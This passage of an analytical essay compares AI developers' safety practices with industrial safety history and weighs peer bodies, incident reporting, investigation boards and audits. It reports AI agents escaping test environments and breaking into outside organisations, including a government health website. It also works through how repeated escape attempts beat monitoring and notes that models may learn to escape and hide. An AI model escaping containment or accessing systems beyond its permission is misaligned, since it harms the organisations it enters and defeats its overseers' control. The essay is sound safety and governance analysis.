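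A developer that runs a model on its own servers can deliver a fix faster than any of the industrial companies could. Every user can get the corrected version at once, and no distant site manager can decide that the lesson does not apply, whereas DuPont depended on each plant to replace its own hoses. However, OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down a family of models in July, and Fladgate reports that an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September, so a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can't correct those copies.

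A bad fix also reaches everybody at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty update to a popular security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Identical copies have the same faults, as France's standard reactors did.

AI companies share lessons less easily because they treat the details of their models as trade secrets and worry about competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from that law so that developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because cooperation could protect the leading companies from new rivals. His suspicion is reasonable, but it leaves developers unsure how much they may tell each other.

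The last step, checking that a change is still there, becomes more important when the product changes every few months. Suppose that each new model has a 90% chance of keeping an old lesson. (This figure is invented.) After five new models, the chance that the lesson has survived is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A developer can run the same automated tests on every new model, which is much easier than inspecting a reactor head through small holes. But the tests only find behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

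### A hazard that keeps trying

Most industrial defences deal with failures that happen more or less by chance. In the Swiss cheese picture, the holes rarely line up. An AI agent that wants to finish a task can try one route after another until it finds a way through. Suppose that each attempt to leave a test environment has a 1% chance of success. (This figure is invented too.) One attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

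1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Stopping the agent after a failed attempt therefore matters a great deal. If a monitor notices nine in ten failed attempts and ends the run each time, the agent's chance of ever getting out drops to about 1.1%. OpenAI's responders instead let the tests resume in July.

This calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and every failure is equally visible. A capable model may get better at both escaping and hiding, so a developer can't assume that a defence which held against last year's model will hold against the next one. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was hard to see, but none of the industrial cases involved a hazard that could learn to get past defences or avoid detection.

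### Robinson's case and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and worked on 12 major launches before resigning in October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted on the blog thezvi, he argues that AI developers need to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow, careful planning and several layers of protection. People will always make mistakes, and the layers are meant to stop one mistake from leading to disaster. He also says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

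David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, mainly criticises the company's practice of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching what happens and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says that this worked well for chatbots but does not suit agents that take actions in the world. Refinery operators cannot learn safety by trial and error for the same reason.

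According to The Indian Express, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Fladgate reports that at the end of September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. But the reply addresses only part of the criticism, because a company can pause after an incident and still lack the layers of protection that would have prevented it. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, accepted Robinson's central point that safety practices from other fields had not become established.

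Another OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", defended iterative deployment by arguing that if it is now clear that developing larger models is too dangerous, the company learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, replied that a company should learn from experience what it cannot learn otherwise, but that releasing a product with known flaws speeds up releases, not learning. The industrial record supports Brundage's view. Refiners had known for decades that open vent stacks were dangerous, and managers at Texas City did not learn from eight more incidents there.

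It is unclear whether AI developers count as high-hazard organisations, because nobody is known to have been injured in the 2026 incidents. Robinson is concerned about future harms, such as attacks on power and water supplies, or a system that people can't shut down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him arguing that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. Nobody can estimate that risk from past accidents. But agents have already broken into organisations that were not part of any test, and developers that waited for deaths before adopting stricter methods would be learning by trial and error.

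Nuclear plants are a less reassuring example than Robinson suggests. Davis-Besse had engineers, auditors, a regulator and a peer body, and all of them missed the corrosion, partly because they relied on one another. Robinson himself does not think redundancy is enough. He expects models to become better at escaping containers than people are at building them, and says that making such models choose safely when nobody is watching requires science that does not yet exist. In the meantime, redundancy would mainly protect against human error.

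### Are AI developers already drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are subject to the same pressures that preceded the loss of Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They describe four mechanisms:

- Pressure to produce makes people who urge caution prove their case.
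- Every success without a disaster seems to show that the next step is safe.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
- Outside oversight loses its independence, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

The 2026 incidents support two of these fairly well. The emails about faster testing suggest production pressure, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not know what other staff had seen. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely on general arguments about benchmark tests and on accounts by former employees, which they say researchers still need to analyse systematically. The fourth mechanism, the erosion of oversight, hardly applies to AI, because they describe oversight there as "embryonic". A developer that writes and enforces its own safety rules has the same conflict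 of interest as Boeing, but not because it weakened a strong regulator.

Barkett and colleagues' three historical cases all ended in disaster, so the comparison cannot show how often organisations with these features avoid one. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

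One suggested way to tell learning from drift is to compare successive versions of each company's safety policy. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, whereas drift should show up as looser rules after a competitor's release. This is a good test and the documents are public, but it is still only a proposal. The new monitoring rules at OpenAI and Anthropic followed safety incidents, which looks like learning, but they also followed a public scandal, when almost any company would tighten its rules. The next few releases will therefore be more informative.

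### Whether a safety culture can be copied

Kroll and colleagues agree that old disasters have lessons for AI, but they doubt that a company can simply adopt the habits of a safer industry. They list six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned, including that constant haste uses up safety margins and that staff hide bad news. In one of their examples, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and they responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI developer could make the same mistake by redesigning an evaluation because it gave an unwelcome result.

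Their central warning, which they credit to the sociologist Susan Silbey, is that engineers cannot install a culture as they would an operating system. A company can appoint an official critic, for example, but in group experiments assigned dissent had little effect when everybody knew it was a formality. Kroll and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a concern will be decisive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing runs is an agreement of this kind. Staff will learn whether the company stands by it when someone stops an expensive run for what turns out to be a false alarm. At Millstone, the reversal of the dismissals persuaded people more than any policy had.

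Kroll and colleagues also object to treating safety as a property of the model, because accidents come from the whole system of people, machines and incentives. This fits Anthropic's break-ins, which required both a mistaken internet connection and a persistent model. But the model also matters, since in Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, newer models caused severe harm less than half as often as the original model in the same surroundings.

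Other sceptics expect most high-reliability practices to fail at AI companies. They argue that checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well and crews do nearly the same thing on every flight, whereas AI research is full of surprises. If a company adopts a burdensome routine that does not fit its work, they expect people to complete it without thinking and then skip it, which would produce the normalisation of deviance the routine was supposed to prevent. They still expect a few practices to transfer, such as reporting without blame and letting a junior pilot challenge the captain.

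The industrial cases give this argument some support, since even DuPont, in the industry where these practices developed, closed an audit finding as soon as the plant had a plan. But the argument is much stronger for the study of how new models behave than for the work around it. Whether a test machine is connected to the internet, who holds a password and which versions of a model are still running are ordinary questions with definite answers, so a checklist suits them well. Most of the human failures in the 2026 incidents were of this kind. Developers can copy industrial routines for these jobs now, without first working out how to predict what a model will do.

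### Four institutions to borrow

Proposals to copy nuclear institutions are common in writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, though domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas they cover. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, changes faster and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI is useful in itself. Finding this out requires knowing why the arrangement worked for nuclear technology.

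| Institution | What made it work | Do AI developers meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer body like INPO | Every company joined, lent experts and feared a regulator that could close plants | Mostly not |
| Confidential reporting, as in aviation | A trusted agency removed names, and people who reported gained some protection | Not yet, and names are harder to hide |
| Independent investigation board | It had no power to punish and was insulated from politics | No such board exists, but their records would suit one |
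| Third-party audits, as in finance | Auditors had common standards and a body that checked their work | Not yet |

#### A peer body

David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues for a similar body for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In his view, INPO worked because the industry supplied its best experts and feared heavier regulation. AI companies will be reluctant to lend key employees to a body that inspects their rivals. Victor thinks it could instead hire some of the many engineers who are worried about AI, if it pays them well.

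The threat of regulation is harder to create. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, so Victor's belief that the US government has lost its ability to intervene credibly is too strong. But a threat supports peer review only if companies can avoid it by being careful, and they have little idea how to avoid a sudden political decision. New York's new law is more predictable but weaker. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

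Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that an accident at one AI company would hurt the others, as an accident at one nuclear utility hurt the rest. The comparison holds only in part, because most utilities were regional monopolies and gained nothing by rushing when another did. An AI developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Bhardwaj acknowledges that one reckless company may make others feel they have to follow.

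The leading developers are planning a different kind of body from INPO. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. It would test new models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed joint work on such a body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies now intend to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

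That removes the outside backing that both Finra and INPO depend on. The July proposal also focuses on testing models, while INPO's visitors watch how people at a plant deal with problems. Testing a finished model would not reveal that security staff had never heard about a warning from researchers. To do INPO's job, the new body would also need to inspect the companies.

#### Confidential reporting

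Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success to several features. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from reports. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish people, and it involved the industry early in designing the system.

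Having a trusted operator did not persuade most American railway companies to join their industry's version of aviation's reporting system. NASA runs both, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join one, given how fiercely those companies compete. They also note that unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

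Incident reports are also harder to anonymise in AI. Removing a pilot's name works because thousands of people might have made the same mistake, but a detailed report about an unreleased model may identify one company and perhaps a team of ten. Pilots want protection from the regulator that licenses them, while AI researchers need protection mainly from their employers. Laws against retaliation may therefore do more for AI researchers who report incidents than immunity from fines.

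After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would make incident notification compulsory. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an official review also recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses. But the announcement did not address limits on how the authorities could use what companies report. Wei and Heim think that learning and punishment usually need separate systems, because a company will volunteer less information if its report may lead to a fine.

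#### An investigation board

Barkett and colleagues want an equivalent for AI of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the regulator and publishes its findings in full. Wei and Heim add that companies and outside experts have a reason to take part in such investigations, because they get access to information about the accident.

An AI board would have some advantages over air investigators, since developers can preserve complete transcripts and rerun the events. It would still need legal access to people and records. In the summer METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI, which left the company's own response outside the investigation. The board would also need to hear about incidents. A plane crash is hard to miss, but the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed anything. Reporting and record-keeping would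 therefore have to be mandatory. With those powers, the board would depend less on voluntary cooperation between rivals than a peer body or a confidential reporting system would, which makes it the most promising of the four proposals.

#### Third-party audits

Audits are the proposal closest to being put into practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses its models internally. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. They think the leading developers should soon reach the second, which requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

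Financial audits have common accounting standards and, in the United States, a board that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and rules to stop companies from seeking out a sympathetic auditor. Audits of AI developers have to be more frequent than INPO's visits every two years or so, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automatic checks, and doing new reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

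Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so they may hire auditors a month before they have standards for them to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

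A company could meet both deadlines with an audit as shallow as the one of La Porte's gas detectors, with the auditor confirming only that the company has a rule for stopping a run. A more useful auditor would set off an unannounced alert at night and time how long the run takes to stop. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2027, according to The Paypers, so a state may be able to require checks that the national accord leaves to the companies.
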